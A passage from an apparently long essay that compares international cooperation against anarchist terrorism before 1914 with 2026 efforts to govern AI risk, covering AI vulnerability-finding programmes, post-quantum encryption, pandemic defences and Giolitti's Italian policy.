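A government that expelled an anarchist only sent him to a neighbouring country, and he could easily return because few people used passports. In the mid-1890s France, Italy, Austria-Hungary and the German states signed bilateral agreements to watch anarchists and exchange information about them. Spain proposed a Europe-wide agreement in December 1893, after the Liceu bombing, but Jensen notes that France and Britain opposed it. Governments tried again after the murder of an empress in 1898. The diplomats drew up promises that most of their governments did not keep, while police officials arranged to deal with one another directly.

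### The Rome conference

Luigi Lucheni, an Italian, killed Empress Elisabeth of Austria on Swiss soil on 10 September 1898, so three governments were involved from the start. The Austrian foreign minister called anarchists "wild beasts without nationality" and proposed an international police league to his Swiss colleague. *'Wild Beasts Without Nationality'* (Deflem 2005) recounts that nothing came of the league, but on 29 September Italy sent out invitations to a conference. It met in Rome from 24 November to 21 December, with 54 delegates from 21 countries, mostly diplomats and other government representatives but also some senior policemen. Jensen calls it the first international meeting held to combat terrorism.

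After long debate, the delegates defined anarchism as any act that aimed to destroy "all social organization" by violent means, and added that it had nothing in common with politics. Jensen (2018), in *The Rise and Fall of the ‘Social Crime’ in Legal Theory*, finds nearly the same wording in an 1892 resolution of the Institute of International Law, a society of eminent jurists. Extradition treaties usually protected political offenders, and the jurists wanted to deny that protection to people who attacked society in general rather than a particular government.

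An English court applied this reasoning in 1894 to Théodule Meunier, whom France wanted for bombing a Paris café and an army barracks. It ruled that a political offence required at least two parties, each trying to impose its own choice of government. Anarchists opposed all governments, so Meunier's bombings were not political offences.

The Rome definition would have been hard to use in court because a prosecutor would have had to prove what the attacker hoped to achieve. Many attackers, such as Angiolillo, wanted to avenge particular abuses, not to destroy society. The definition also depended on the attacker's political aims while denying that they were political.

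The delegates recommended that each government should:

- punish the illegitimate possession or use of explosives, membership of anarchist organisations, anarchist propaganda and help given to anarchists;
- limit press coverage of anarchist activities;
- make death the mandatory penalty for assassinating a head of state;
- extradite anyone who tried to kill or kidnap a sovereign or head of state;
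- set up a central office to watch anarchists and exchange information with its counterparts abroad;
- adopt the *portrait parlé*, Bertillon's standard verbal description of a suspect.

Britain alone refused to sign. It already had explosives acts and had long sheltered political refugees, and its government would not commit Parliament to new laws against membership and propaganda.

The other governments signed but did little about the legislation. France, which already had its own laws from 1893 and 1894, declined to approve an agreement on police cooperation because of difficulties "from the political point of view". The French ambassador who attended thought the final document was worthless.

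The police officials achieved more, in two secret meetings arranged during the conference by Sir Howard Vincent, a British delegate who had founded Scotland Yard's detective department. They agreed to cooperate more closely and exchange more information, and kept the agreement off the record. Vincent later claimed that the Rome conference had prevented anarchist outrages for a year and a half, though a lull that long could easily have been chance. It ended in 1900, when a Belgian teenager shot at the Prince of Wales in Brussels and Bresci killed King Umberto. Bresci had come from the United States, which had not taken part in the conference.

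Several governments did set up the central offices. *International Cooperation of Political Police in Europe, 1815–1914* (Liang, 1980) describes the Austrian one, at police headquarters in Vienna. Its staff kept files on all important anarchists, including Austrians living abroad, using information from newspapers, foreign offices and trusted informants. The Austrian government told officials to use the telephone and telegraph and to leave formal greetings out of their letters. It also wanted them to avoid the delays of diplomatic procedure.

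The delegates could not agree on one international bureau to connect these offices. Deflem explains that the host country would have been the only one in touch with all the others, and no government would allow a rival that advantage.

### The attentat clause

The promise to extradite assassins came from an older Belgian law. After a failed attempt to kill Napoleon III in 1854, France had trouble getting suspects back from Belgium because Belgian law protected political offenders. In 1856 Belgium passed an exception for attacks on foreign heads of state and their families. Lawyers called it the Belgian clause or the attentat clause, from the French word for an attack. Under a treaty with this clause, a man who shoots a king cannot avoid extradition by claiming his crime was political.

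Deflem counts the clause among the few Rome proposals that several countries put into law, and Jensen credits the conference with spreading it. The clause applied to any assassin, so a prosecutor had to prove only who the victim was, which was much easier than proving that the killer wanted to destroy society.

The clause protected tyrants as well as elected presidents, but it did not cover ordinary victims, so France could not have used it against a man who bombed a café. At a Pan-American conference in 1901 and 1902, the United States and sixteen Latin American countries signed a treaty with a broader rule, which allowed extradition for "acts of anarchism", although they had no accepted legal definition of those acts.

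### The St Petersburg Protocol

After an anarchist killed President McKinley in 1901, Russia and Germany proposed a new agreement. On 14 March 1904, ten governments signed a secret protocol in St Petersburg: Russia, Romania, Serbia, Bulgaria, the Ottoman Empire, Austria-Hungary, Germany, Denmark, Sweden and Norway. Spain and Portugal joined that June. Switzerland took part without formally joining, and Luxembourg made a separate agreement with only Germany and Russia.

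The signatories agreed on procedures for expelling anarchists, including sending them back to their home countries. Each would have a central anti-anarchist office, and these offices would communicate directly.

Italy and the United States both stayed out, although Italy's king and the American president had been assassinated within fourteen months of each other. Italian officials feared that expulsion would become disguised extradition. A man facing extradition had legal protections, but a government could simply expel him across the border to the waiting police of his own country. Italy also did not want thousands of its anarchists back, and had no legal means of keeping them out.

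President Theodore Roosevelt called for an international treaty against anarchism. But his secretary of state, John Hay, disliked the Germans and Russians, and the Senate could not ratify a secret treaty in public session. The United States also had no national police force to carry out such a treaty.

France and Britain offered to help with police matters but would not sign the protocol. Jensen sees a political divide, since the conservative eastern empires backed it and most of western Europe rejected it. France's absence did Russia little harm, because Russia's Paris office already had its own arrangements with the French. Spain was hurt more, because France and Italy, two of the countries whose help it most needed, were outside the agreement.

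In November 1913 Spain asked Germany to invite Italy, the United States, Argentina, Brazil, Cuba and Panama, where many anarchists lived, but none of the six countries joined. Spain also wanted ships' captains to keep track of anarchists on board.

### From Rome to Interpol

The sociologist Mathieu Deflem argues that such treaties failed because they reflected disputes between the governments that made them, while police forces were building working ties of their own. In *Bureaucratization and Social Control*, he sets two conditions for lasting cooperation. Police forces must be independent enough of their governments to treat foreign officers as fellow professionals. They must also agree that some kind of international crime requires them to work together.

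Three attempts at a permanent organisation illustrate the argument. In April 1914 Prince Albert I of Monaco hosted a congress of about 300 people from 24 countries, mostly magistrates and government representatives. The French far outnumbered the rest. They wanted a bureau in Paris and French as the common language, which a German observer later dismissed as "dangerous dreams". The First World War ended the plan, though Deflem thinks it would have failed anyway.

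New York's police commissioner, Richard Enright, founded a rival organisation in 1922. It was independent enough of politicians, but it attracted only five foreign delegates, and American police saw little crime that crossed the Atlantic.

In 1923 Johannes Schober, the police chief of Vienna, succeeded in founding the International Criminal Police Commission, the forerunner of Interpol. Its members dealt with ordinary crime, such as forgery and drug trafficking, and avoided political matters. The Vienna headquarters passed on requests and published notices of wanted people, but did not start its own investigations. Membership grew from 22 representatives to 58 by 1934.

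Deflem argues that the political nature of anarchism does not by itself explain why the anti-anarchist treaties failed. The treaties of 1904 and 1910 against trafficking women for prostitution dealt with a plainly ordinary crime, yet they also had little influence on police work. Deflem attributes this to the absence of a separate meeting where police officials could settle the practical details, as they had in Rome.

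Jensen thinks more highly of the two anti-anarchist agreements. He thinks they encouraged police to exchange information and added to a general improvement in European intelligence, which probably prevented some attacks in Italy. But he cannot point to a specific attack that either agreement stopped.

Both scholars think the contacts between police mattered most, and they differ mainly over how much credit the diplomats deserve. Jensen's view seems fair for Rome, where the police could meet secretly only because governments had called a conference. The case for the St Petersburg Protocol is weaker, because historians of the Russian secret police consider it unimportant.

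Police cooperation also had limits, because officers who trusted one another could find and arrest a suspect, but only governments could extradite him. *Securing Europe* suggests giving professional experts more autonomy today instead of building a supranational police organisation. Yet in its main example, the Fenian plot of 1896, no government would extradite the men the police had arrested.

### What parliaments and courts did not see

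Police could cooperate quickly partly because few people outside the police had a say. The Rome minutes and the St Petersburg Protocol were secret, so parliaments could not debate them properly. A man whose file went from Vienna to another capital had no practical way to learn about it or correct a mistake. Mistakes were likely because officials used the word "anarchist" loosely.

Some governments eventually took back control. When Germany expelled Italian anarchists, Switzerland had been delivering them directly to the Italian police. In the autumn of 1913 it stopped doing this and insisted on diplomatic channels. The Germans thought the Swiss were worried about the views of their socialist party. Sweden, Norway and Portugal ended direct police communication over expulsions early in 1914. The change slowed the system but gave ministers, who might have to answer to a parliament, a chance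 to refuse.

The Vienna commission of 1923 began with even less outside control. No treaty created it, it had no recognised legal status, and its members sought their governments' approval only after it was running. Enright had taken a similar view of politicians in New York, saying, "They don't know what we are doing."

Despite its police independence, the commission came under Nazi influence from the 1930s (Deflem, 2005, in *Book Symposium*). Germany annexed Austria in March 1938 and took over the commission's headquarters, including its files on people from many countries. The United States officially joined the commission three months later. In 1940, Reinhard Heydrich, who ran the Nazi security police, became its president.

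European police refounded Interpol in 1946. Its constitution now forbids it to intervene in political matters, and people can ask an independent commission to correct or delete the files Interpol holds on them. Governments have still used Interpol notices to pursue exiled opponents.

### The convention that never took effect

On 9 October 1934 a gunman killed King Alexander of Yugoslavia in Marseille, and the French foreign minister, Louis Barthou, also died. The Ustaša, a Croatian nationalist group, had organised the attack with Mussolini's support. Italian courts refused to extradite two of the organisers because they considered the crime political.

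The old definition did not fit these killers, who wanted a state of their own, so the League of Nations drew up a new convention in November 1937. It defined terrorism as criminal acts directed against a state and did not mention anarchists. Twenty-four states signed it, but only India, then under British rule, ratified it, so it never took effect. Even in force, it would have been hard to enforce against a government that supported the terrorists, such as Italy, which left the League a month after the signing.

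### The Paris Call

International agreements on AI have also begun with promises that each government can interpret for itself. On 9 November 2026, French President Emmanuel Macron hosted a meeting that produced the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six countries that signed: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. Ten companies also signed, including Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI.

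The declaration stayed open to new signatories. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), published the next day, adds Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone to the signatories but omits Sakana AI, one of the ten companies. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* that the American treasury secretary took part in the discussions, but the United States did not sign. China, Google and Meta did not sign either. The absence of the United States and China, the two leading AI powers, is a more serious gap than any in the St Petersburg Protocol.

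The signatories promised a common framework for testing the most advanced models, especially for risks of cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and loss of control. They did not agree on how dangerous a model must be before its developer has to stop. Developers promised to disclose known risks and to support independent testing "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", which gives a reluctant company wide discretion. CeSIA, a French AI safety group, complained that the declaration lacks enforcement power.

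Developers also promised to be able to shut down models "within their control", which excludes copies of published models. The signatories acknowledged that people strip the safeguards from open-weight models, but did not promise any particular remedy.

The declaration is at least public, and its signatories agreed to publish their test results, except for sensitive findings. They also want companies and governments to share early warnings of serious harm. These warnings could include information about individual users, but the declaration sets no rules on what companies may share or how a user could challenge the disclosure. Files on suspected anarchists also crossed borders without such rules.

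### The call for a global framework

Other leaders want a wider agreement. On 21 September, politicians from more than twenty countries called for stronger human oversight of the most advanced AI systems, according to Le Monde Informatique's *Appel à renforcer le contrôle de l'IA*. Britain hopes to take international AI standards to the G20 group of large economies in 2027 (Libnanews' *Sécurité internationale de l’IA* (2026)).

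On 23 November 2026, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called on countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight, within a year (Al Jazeera, *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*, November 2026). The UN includes both the United States and China, an advantage over the Paris Call. But the League took three years after the Marseille murders to produce its convention, and then could not get governments to ratify it. Guterres's term ends on 31 December, so his successor will have to take up the proposal.

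### AI institutes and police

Technical cooperation on AI began before these appeals. Britain and the United States announced government institutes to test advanced models in November 2023. A year later nine countries and the European Union, but not China, launched a network of such institutes, now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science.

The network's members have tested models together and compared their methods. An early exercise showed that small differences in how a test is set up can change its results. The British and American institutes also tested some models together before release. This depended on the companies' permission, which no treaty required them to give.

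| Test | Rome conference, 1898 | Police commission, 1923 | Paris Call, 2026 | Network of AI institutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Definition | Violence meant to destroy all social organisation | Ordinary crime, without politics | Broad list of AI dangers, with no agreed limits | Shared ways of measuring what models can do |
| Membership | All of Europe, though Britain did not sign | Police forces, mostly European | A few states and companies, without the United States or China | Nine countries and the EU at its launch, without China |
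| Information exchange | Direct contact between national offices | Wanted notices and police messages | Promised warnings and published test results | Joint tests and common methods |
| Enforcement | Left to each government | Left to national police | Left to each government and company | None |
| Accountability | Secret minutes | No treaty and little outside control | Public text, but nobody to check compliance | Each institute answers to its own government |

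Police handle AI-assisted crime through the channels they already used for other crimes, including Interpol, Europol and the Budapest Convention of 2001, a cybercrime treaty. There is no international police organisation specifically for AI-assisted crime. Each member of the convention must keep a contact point open day and night so that foreign police can quickly ask for help, for instance in preserving computer data before someone deletes it.

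In February 2025 Danish police led an operation in 19 countries against a group that distributed AI-generated images of child abuse. Europol, the European Union's police agency, announced 25 arrests and said the case had been exceptionally difficult for investigators because many countries had no laws covering such images.

Ransomware gangs, which lock victims' files and demand payment, show another limit. In 2024 British, American and European police seized the servers of LockBit, one of the largest gangs. The man they identified as its leader lives in Russia, which has not handed him over, and AI will not make such suspects easier to extradite.

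A wider UN convention against cybercrime opened for signature in October 2025 and needs 40 ratifications to take effect. Human rights groups fear that repressive governments will use it to obtain data about their critics. Liberal governments had a similar worry about the eastern empires in 1904.

### Which is moving faster

The AI institutes have cooperated much as the police did in Deflem's account. Specialists were testing models across borders two years before the Paris Call, and its signatories now look to the same network to make test results comparable. To test models together, the institutes only have to agree on a method, not on what a treaty should forbid.

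Treaties and laws have not always been slower than informal cooperation. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the European Union, opened a binding convention on AI for signature in September 2024. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes, which cannot bind anyone, first met two months later. The convention exempts national security and gives governments considerable freedom over how to regulate private companies. The European Union's AI Act goes further and binds any company that offers its models in the EU's 27 member countries.

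The institutes also have less independence than Deflem thought the police needed. Schober's colleagues in 1923 belonged to large, established forces with powers of arrest and their own files. The AI institutes are a few years old and depend on their governments for money and on companies for access to their models. In June 2025 the Trump administration renamed the American institute, dropping "safety" from its title, and gave more weight to American competitiveness. A new government can change an institute's purpose within months without the agreement of the network's other members.

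## Protecting targets and repairing weaknesses

Governments used explosives laws, trials, informers and treaties to try to stop attackers. They could also make attacks less damaging by guarding likely victims, dismantling bombs and repairing weak points. Writers on AI call this approach resilience, meaning a society's ability to withstand attacks and recover from them.

### Guarding rulers

Rulers in the 1890s often appeared in public with little protection. Caserio reached President Carnot by jumping onto the step of his open carriage in Lyon. Empress Elisabeth had declined a police escort in Geneva and was walking to a steamer with one companion when Lucheni stabbed her.

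Jensen describes a near revolution around 1900 in how leaders were guarded, as a personal and improvised arrangement became a permanent job for officials. Britain's Special Branch guarded monarchs and ministers from 1883, and the Berlin police began to protect the Kaiser systematically in the 1890s. Italy created a special police unit for its king in the autumn of 1900, a few months after Bresci killed Umberto. Greece set up a service partly on the Italian model in January 1914, ten months after a gunman killed King George I.

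The United States gave the job of protecting presidents to the Secret Service, which the Treasury had founded in 1865 to catch counterfeiters. Its agents had guarded presidents occasionally since 1894, and some were standing near McKinley when Czolgosz shot him in Buffalo in September 1901. Czolgosz had hidden a revolver under a handkerchief and joined the line to shake the president's hand, and nobody checked what he was holding. In 1902 the Secret Service began protecting the president full-time, at first with two agents at the White House.

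After William McKinley's assassination in 1901, no American president was assassinated until 1963, and an anarchist who shot at Italy's king in 1912 missed. Guards probably helped, but attacks were also becoming rarer in most of Europe. Protection still sometimes failed. A police informer shot the Russian prime minister Stolypin in a heavily policed opera house, and an anarchist shot the Spanish prime minister Canalejas as he looked in a bookshop window in Madrid.

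Protecting rulers limited their freedom of movement and also affected ordinary people's freedom. Kaiser Wilhelm II stayed away from Egypt in 1898 because he feared the Italian anarchists living there. The Special Branch guarded ministers and also spied on refugees. In 1917 Congress made it a crime to threaten the president, and wartime prosecutors used the law against people who had made angry remarks about Woodrow Wilson. The Supreme Court narrowed the law in *Watts v. United States* (1969), which overturned the conviction of an 18-year-old who had joked at a rally that if the army drafted him, he would shoot President Lyndon Johnson.

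### Bomb disposal

Moving an unexploded bomb could be as dangerous as leaving it in place. In 1892, Paris police carried Émile Henry's bomb to their station, where it exploded. Jensen notes that Britain and France created facilities in the 1890s for the safe, "or mostly safe", disposal of bombs. The British one was on Duck Island in St James's Park, in central London but away from houses. Vivian Majendie, the government's chief inspector of explosives, had already taken apart Fenian devices in the 1880s.

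Bomb disposal did not restrict anyone's liberty, and a city needed only a few experts and an isolated site. But it worked only if someone found the bomb before it went off, so it was no use against a man who threw one from a theatre balcony.

### Cafés and theatres

The new bodyguards protected a few people whose movements the police usually knew in advance. A city had too many cafés, theatres and processions to guard in the same way. On the night he bombed the Café Terminus, Henry first looked into several fashionable cafés and moved on because they had too few customers.

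Guarding a ruler could mean that a bomb hit bystanders instead, as in Madrid in 1906. Jensen writes that the serious attempts on Alfonso XIII's life between 1905 and 1913 killed scores of people.

States later protected some crowded places by controlling the entrances. The United States began searching all airline passengers in 1973, and hijackings there soon fell sharply. But an airport has only a few entrances to control, and its passengers will tolerate a queue, while few people would accept the same search every time they went to a café.

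### Finding software flaws faster than fixing them

A city cannot rebuild every café to withstand a bomb, but one correction to a computer program, called a patch, can protect everyone who installs it. Someone first has to find the security flaw, or vulnerability, confirm that it is real and tell the program's maintainers. The maintainers then write and test the patch, and users have to install it. AI has sped up finding flaws far more than the other steps.

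By mid-November 2026, researchers had recorded more than 100,000 vulnerabilities that year, over twice the total for 2025, according to Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (November 2026). The security firm VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI. The share that attackers exploit has stayed near 1.4%, so the number of exploited flaws that defenders face has roughly doubled, to about 1,400.

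In April 2026 Anthropic started Project Glasswing, which gave about 50 organisations early access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model it had not released to the public. Within weeks the organisations had found more than ten thousand serious flaws, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with an older model.

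Anthropic also scanned open-source programs, whose code anyone can read and volunteers often maintain. Its dashboard (Anthropic, 2026) shows the work's progress as of 2 November.

| Stage | Number of flaws |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws that the models found | 37,966 |
| Flaws that outside security firms reviewed | 6,376 |
| Flaws that those firms confirmed as real | 6,009 |
| Flaws that Anthropic reported to maintainers, many without outside review | 5,087 |
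| Flaws that maintainers patched, as far as Anthropic knows | 629 |

Anthropic's public ledger, which lists individual findings, shows fewer fixes. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reports that 217 flaws in the ledger were marked as fixed, while another 4,866 had gone to maintainers. The count comes from Patrick Garrity, who points out in VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) that the ledger had gained only 15 fixes since September.

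The ledger is probably out of date. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) put the dashboard's total at 421 patches in September, an increase of about 200, while the ledger had barely changed. *Glasswing* (Cornelißen, 2026) notes that the ledger omits partners' repairs to their own software, and that VulnCheck sells vulnerability data. But even by Anthropic's higher figure, maintainers had patched only about one in eight of the open-source flaws Anthropic had reported.

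Some maintainers had asked Anthropic to slow down because they needed more time to write patches. Others received reports that were not worth their time. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used data-transfer program curl, examined 34 reports from Anthropic and found that 19 did not describe vulnerabilities and six described minor ones. Of the flaws that both Claude and the maintainers had rated, Claude rated 91.5% as high or critical, while the maintainers rated 51.3% that way.

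VulnCheck also argues that the danger was exaggerated, because attackers are known to have used only two of the 442 published flaws it credits Anthropic with finding. This is weak evidence, since a flaw that maintainers repair in time should go unused.

AI can write patches too, but less reliably than it finds flaws. *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D* (Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet) tested two leading models on six serious and complicated flaws. The models seldom closed every route to an attack without changing how the program behaved. Sometimes they added code that passed the tests but left the underlying problem in place. All six cases were difficult, however, and both models now have newer successors. Companies repairing their own code have moved faster than volunteers. Anthropic says that customers used a publicly available Claude model to patch over 2,100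 flaws in three weeks, but does not say how many of those patches were complete.

### The PHP emergency

About 70% of websites use the programming language PHP. *PHP had a rough week for security* (Whittaker, 2026) reports that researchers noticed several worrying bugs in PHP in 2024, but the bugs remained because nobody could exploit them. In 2026 a team at the security group Calif used AI to help turn them into working attacks that let an outsider take control of a server without a password. The team reported the problem to the PHP Foundation, which maintains the language.

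On 21 October the PHP team released emergency patches for two critical flaws, which became known as PHP2Shell. Word of the flaws had leaked before the patches were out, and many people feared that attackers with AI would exploit them before they were repaired. The BBC, the Wikimedia Foundation and others temporarily limited access to their sites (Irei, 2026, *PHP2Shell postmortem*). Slashdot's *Zoe Kleinman* (2026) quotes the BBC's technology editor, who compared the affair to "an unexploded bomb" and had never seen such a public, global response to an attack that had not happened. *PHP2Shell* (Popular AI, 2026) notes that the restrictions were precautions and do not show that anyone had hacked those sites.

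By 26 October, attackers had broken into decoy servers that a researcher had left vulnerable, but nobody had reported mass attacks, according to SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* (October 2026).

Constantin (2026) reports in *PHP2Shell* that OpenAI said frontier AI had found the problem before attackers did. But according to Whittaker, people had seen the bugs two years earlier, and AI helped show that they were dangerous. This is bad news for maintainers with a long list of minor bugs, because a better model may show that some of those are dangerous too.

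In December Irei asked whether the response had been "mass hysteria". The lack of mass attacks that week does not settle the question, because either quick patching or an exaggerated threat would explain it. The repair also had advantages that many others lack. One organisation could issue the same patch to everyone, and many websites could close for a while without endangering anyone, which is harder for a hospital to do with its systems.

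### Early access for defenders

Programmes like Glasswing aim to help defenders find flaws before attackers have equally good tools. Todd's *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part* reports that in October 2026 Anthropic merged Glasswing with its scheme for verifying security professionals and created three levels of access. The next day the company offered free scans to open-source projects. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reports that a shortage of people to check the findings still limited the work. Anthropic had also sent nearly 5,000 unchecked reports to maintainers who asked for all findings, leaving them to do much of the checking.

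Glasswing's first partners included large technology companies and banks, much as the first bodyguards went to kings and presidents. But unlike a bodyguard, who protects one person, a patch to Firefox protects every user who installs it. The people most at risk depend on organisations that lack the staff to install patches or look for flaws in their own systems. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026) names schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies. It calls Glasswing important but insufficient, and puts open-weight models only months behind the best closed ones, which would give defenders a head start of only months.

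### Replacing encryption

The cryptographic weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI are keeping secret need a slower kind of repair. Much of the encryption on the internet relies on mathematical problems that a large quantum computer could solve. Post-quantum encryption relies on different problems. NIST, the American standards agency, published its first standards for it in August 2024, and its draft plan allowed until 2035 to retire the older methods.

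That timetable now looks slow. Anthropic and OpenAI said in their joint statement of December 2026 that the weaknesses did not affect the new American standards, and that both companies would complete their switch in the first half of 2027. The NSA urged operators of the most sensitive American networks to "immediately accelerate" theirs, according to The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (December 2026).

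An organisation first has to find every place where it uses the old encryption, including card readers and factory equipment that may be hard to update. Both ends of a connection then need to support the new method. Many browsers and websites already combine an old method with a new one, so an attacker would have to break both. New encryption cannot protect messages that a spy has already recorded and hopes to decrypt later.

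The replacement could have weaknesses of its own. On 30 November Anthropic published a quantum attack on some lattice problems, the type of mathematical problem on which two of the new standards rely. The Cryptography Incident Review Group's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (November 2026) reports that a panel of cryptographers judged that the attack did not break either standard but expected it to improve. The panel still advised organisations to continue the switch. NIST has also approved a signature method that does not use lattices, which defenders could use as a fallback.

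### Resilience and liberty

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) that governments should rely mainly on resilience. They reject most nonproliferation measures, such as export controls and bans on open-weight models.

Part of their argument is practical. A model cannot distinguish a marketer's request for help with a persuasive email from a fraudster's. A filter that catches fraudulent emails works no matter which model or person wrote them. If a thief leaks a dangerous model, or training becomes cheap, a society that relied on nonproliferation and neglected its other defences has little protection.

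Narayanan and Kapoor's argument about liberty starts from experts' disagreement over how dangerous AI is. They think estimates of catastrophic risk have no firm basis, and that a state should not restrict people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. Requiring a licence to build models restricts many developers who mean no harm, while spending money on better defences restricts nobody and is useful even if the worst forecasts are wrong.

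Kapoor and Narayanan add in their 2026 essay that restrictions would have to keep growing. As powerful models became easier to build, a government would need control over open models, then over access to hosted ones. Each later technology could justify further powers. They cite as a precedent the dynamite bombings, which helped expand FBI surveillance.

Some resilience measures are also forms of access control. For biology, Kapoor and Narayanan recommend screening orders for synthetic DNA and tracking access to dangerous materials. These measures still affect far fewer people than restrictions on AI models would, and they apply to things with an obvious connection to a weapon.

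Governments have done little of what Kapoor and Narayanan recommend. The two suggest this is because resilience needs legislation, funding and cooperation among many agencies, while a president can act alone against a few AI companies. They add that restrictions are morally satisfying because they put the burden on the companies that create the risk.

### Defences against pandemics

A software patch can reach millions of computers within hours, but a factory has to make every dose of a vaccine and someone has to give it. Scientists designed Covid-19 vaccines within days of seeing the virus's genetic sequence in January 2020, but no country authorised one after large trials until December, when Britain did.

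CEPI, an international coalition that funds vaccine research, wants to reduce this delay to 100 days. Even that may be too slow for a fast outbreak. If 100 people were infected and the number doubled every week, about two million would be infected after 100 days.

Some defences against pandemics work without a vaccine. Laboratories can test sewage for unfamiliar viruses, hospitals can store reusable respirators, and better ventilation slows the spread of airborne diseases, whether or not they were released deliberately. Narayanan and Kapoor note a long-standing complaint that governments spend far too little on preventing pandemics. In August 2025 the American health department cancelled 22 mRNA vaccine projects worth nearly $500 million, arguing that such vaccines protected poorly against respiratory infections. Many scientists disagreed, since mRNA vaccines are among the quickest to adapt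 to a new virus.

In *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?*, Nielsen (2024) doubts that defences will always be enough. He asks whether science will discover "recipes for ruin", cheap and simple instructions that would let a small group do catastrophic damage. None is known today. He accepts that preparation matters, because a disease that would devastate one population may do little to another with immunity. But he thinks some recipes could be extremely hard to defend against in any circumstances, so the only protection would be to avoid the research that leads to them. He writes that many people see engineered pathogens as the most imminent danger.

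Narayanan and Kapoor answer that information about biological weapons is already easy to find, and that controls on materials and equipment work whether or not a terrorist uses AI. Their argument is convincing as long as the physical steps of making a weapon remain difficult. If those steps became easy, a country could respond well to an attack and still lose a great many people before its vaccines were ready.

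Kapoor and Narayanan accept some delay because they think testing models before release could give defenders more time, though they expect restrictions on access to gain a few months at most. A few months can be enough to patch a programming language, but building vaccine factories and improving ventilation in a country's schools takes years. Governments would have to start that work before they knew whether the attack they were preparing for was possible.

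## Why anarchist bombing declined in some countries and not in others

By 1914 anarchist attacks were rare in Italy, France and Britain, but Spain still had bombings and assassinations. All four countries had explosives laws and police who watched anarchists, so these measures alone cannot explain the difference.

*The Pre-1914 Anarchist “Lone Wolf” Terrorist and Governmental Responses* (Jensen, 2014) contrasts two kinds of government response. "Macro" measures were mass arrests and new laws against the press, meetings and associations. "Micro" measures were better police intelligence and better protection for leaders. Italy relied mainly on macro measures in the 1890s and micro measures after 1900, so it offers the best before-and-after comparison.

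### Giolitti's policy in Italy

In the 1890s Italy used special laws, military courts and forced residence on islands against anarchists, but its detectives knew very little about them. In 1874 police spies had successfully infiltrated the groups behind a rising that the Russian anarchist Mikhail Bakunin was planning near Bologna. But they had no group to infiltrate in 1894, when unknown bombers struck parliament and two ministries and killed two people. Prime Minister Crispi complained that Italy had practically no detective service. Jensen describes the government and the anarchists of those years as striking at symbols of each other.

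Giovanni Giolitti became interior minister in February 1901, the year after Bresci shot King Umberto, and dominated Italian politics until 1914, mostly as prime minister. He refused to pass anti-anarchist laws or sign new international agreements against anarchists, though he honored existing agreements. Italy stopped trying anarchists in military courts and stopped confining them without a conviction. Jensen knows of no verified case of Italian police torturing an anarchist between 1900 and Mussolini's rule.

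A bombing in Livorno soon tested this restraint. In October 1902 a large bomb outside a seminary killed a 12-year-old boy and injured two other children. Giolitti telegraphed the local prefect to find the bombers "at whatever cost" and to offer rewards if necessary. The police arrested several people, and one of the injured children identified an alleged anarchist as the bomber, but the man had an alibi and several witnesses. The police never conclusively solved the case. After a similar bombing in Barcelona six years earlier, the authorities had tortured prisoners until they confessed.

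Giolitti also changed how the government treated workers. In a speech in February 1901, he argued that it should stay neutral in wage disputes and stop treating unions as enemies. Strikes multiplied and unions grew. But soldiers still killed at least three people during a miners' strike at Buggerru in Sardinia in September 1904, and unions responded with a general strike. Giolitti let the strike end on its own, then called an election in which the Socialists lost seats. He had offered their leader, Filippo Turati, a cabinet post in 1903, and in 1912 he extended the vote to nearly all adult men.

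Meanwhile he enlarged the police and their network of informers abroad, which helped them stop several plots. He said little about this in public.

Giolitti worked hardest to avoid publicity after an attack on the king. In March 1912 Antonio D'Alba, a bricklayer who had recently lost his job, shot at Victor Emmanuel III in Rome. He missed but badly wounded a guard before a security man on a bicycle overpowered him. Giolitti told parliament about D'Alba's robberies and his conviction for abusing his parents, but did not mention that he called himself an anarchist. The government mostly kept his picture out of the newspapers. D'Alba had an ordinary jury trial, with one of Italy's most famous lawyers defending him. He received thirty years in prison, and nobody tried to avenge him.

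This approach suited the fashionable theories of Cesare Lombroso, an Italian criminologist who claimed that anarchist assassins were often epileptic, insane or degenerate. Scientists later rejected much of his work, but it helped Italians see an assassin as a disturbed criminal instead of a rebel. That description fitted D'Alba, who said a ghost had urged him to kill, much better than it would have fitted Bresci, who was avenging the dead of Milan.

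Giolitti had good reason to worry about publicity. Before he shot President McKinley, Czolgosz read a rumour in "some capitalist paper" that comrades had chosen Bresci to kill the king, and he asked a Cleveland anarchist about it. But a government that can keep an assassin's picture out of the newspapers may also be able to keep out news that embarrasses it.

### Italy, France, Britain and Spain compared

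| | Italy, 1890s | Italy, 1901–1914 | France after 1894 | Britain, 1890s–1914 | Spain, 1890s–1914 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repression | Special laws, military courts, confinement without conviction | Ordinary law, with harsh sentences | Harsh laws still in force, but an amnesty in 1895 | Few special laws | Mass arrests, torture, military courts |
| Police intelligence | Poor | Much better, at home and abroad | Long-established political police | Good | Poor |
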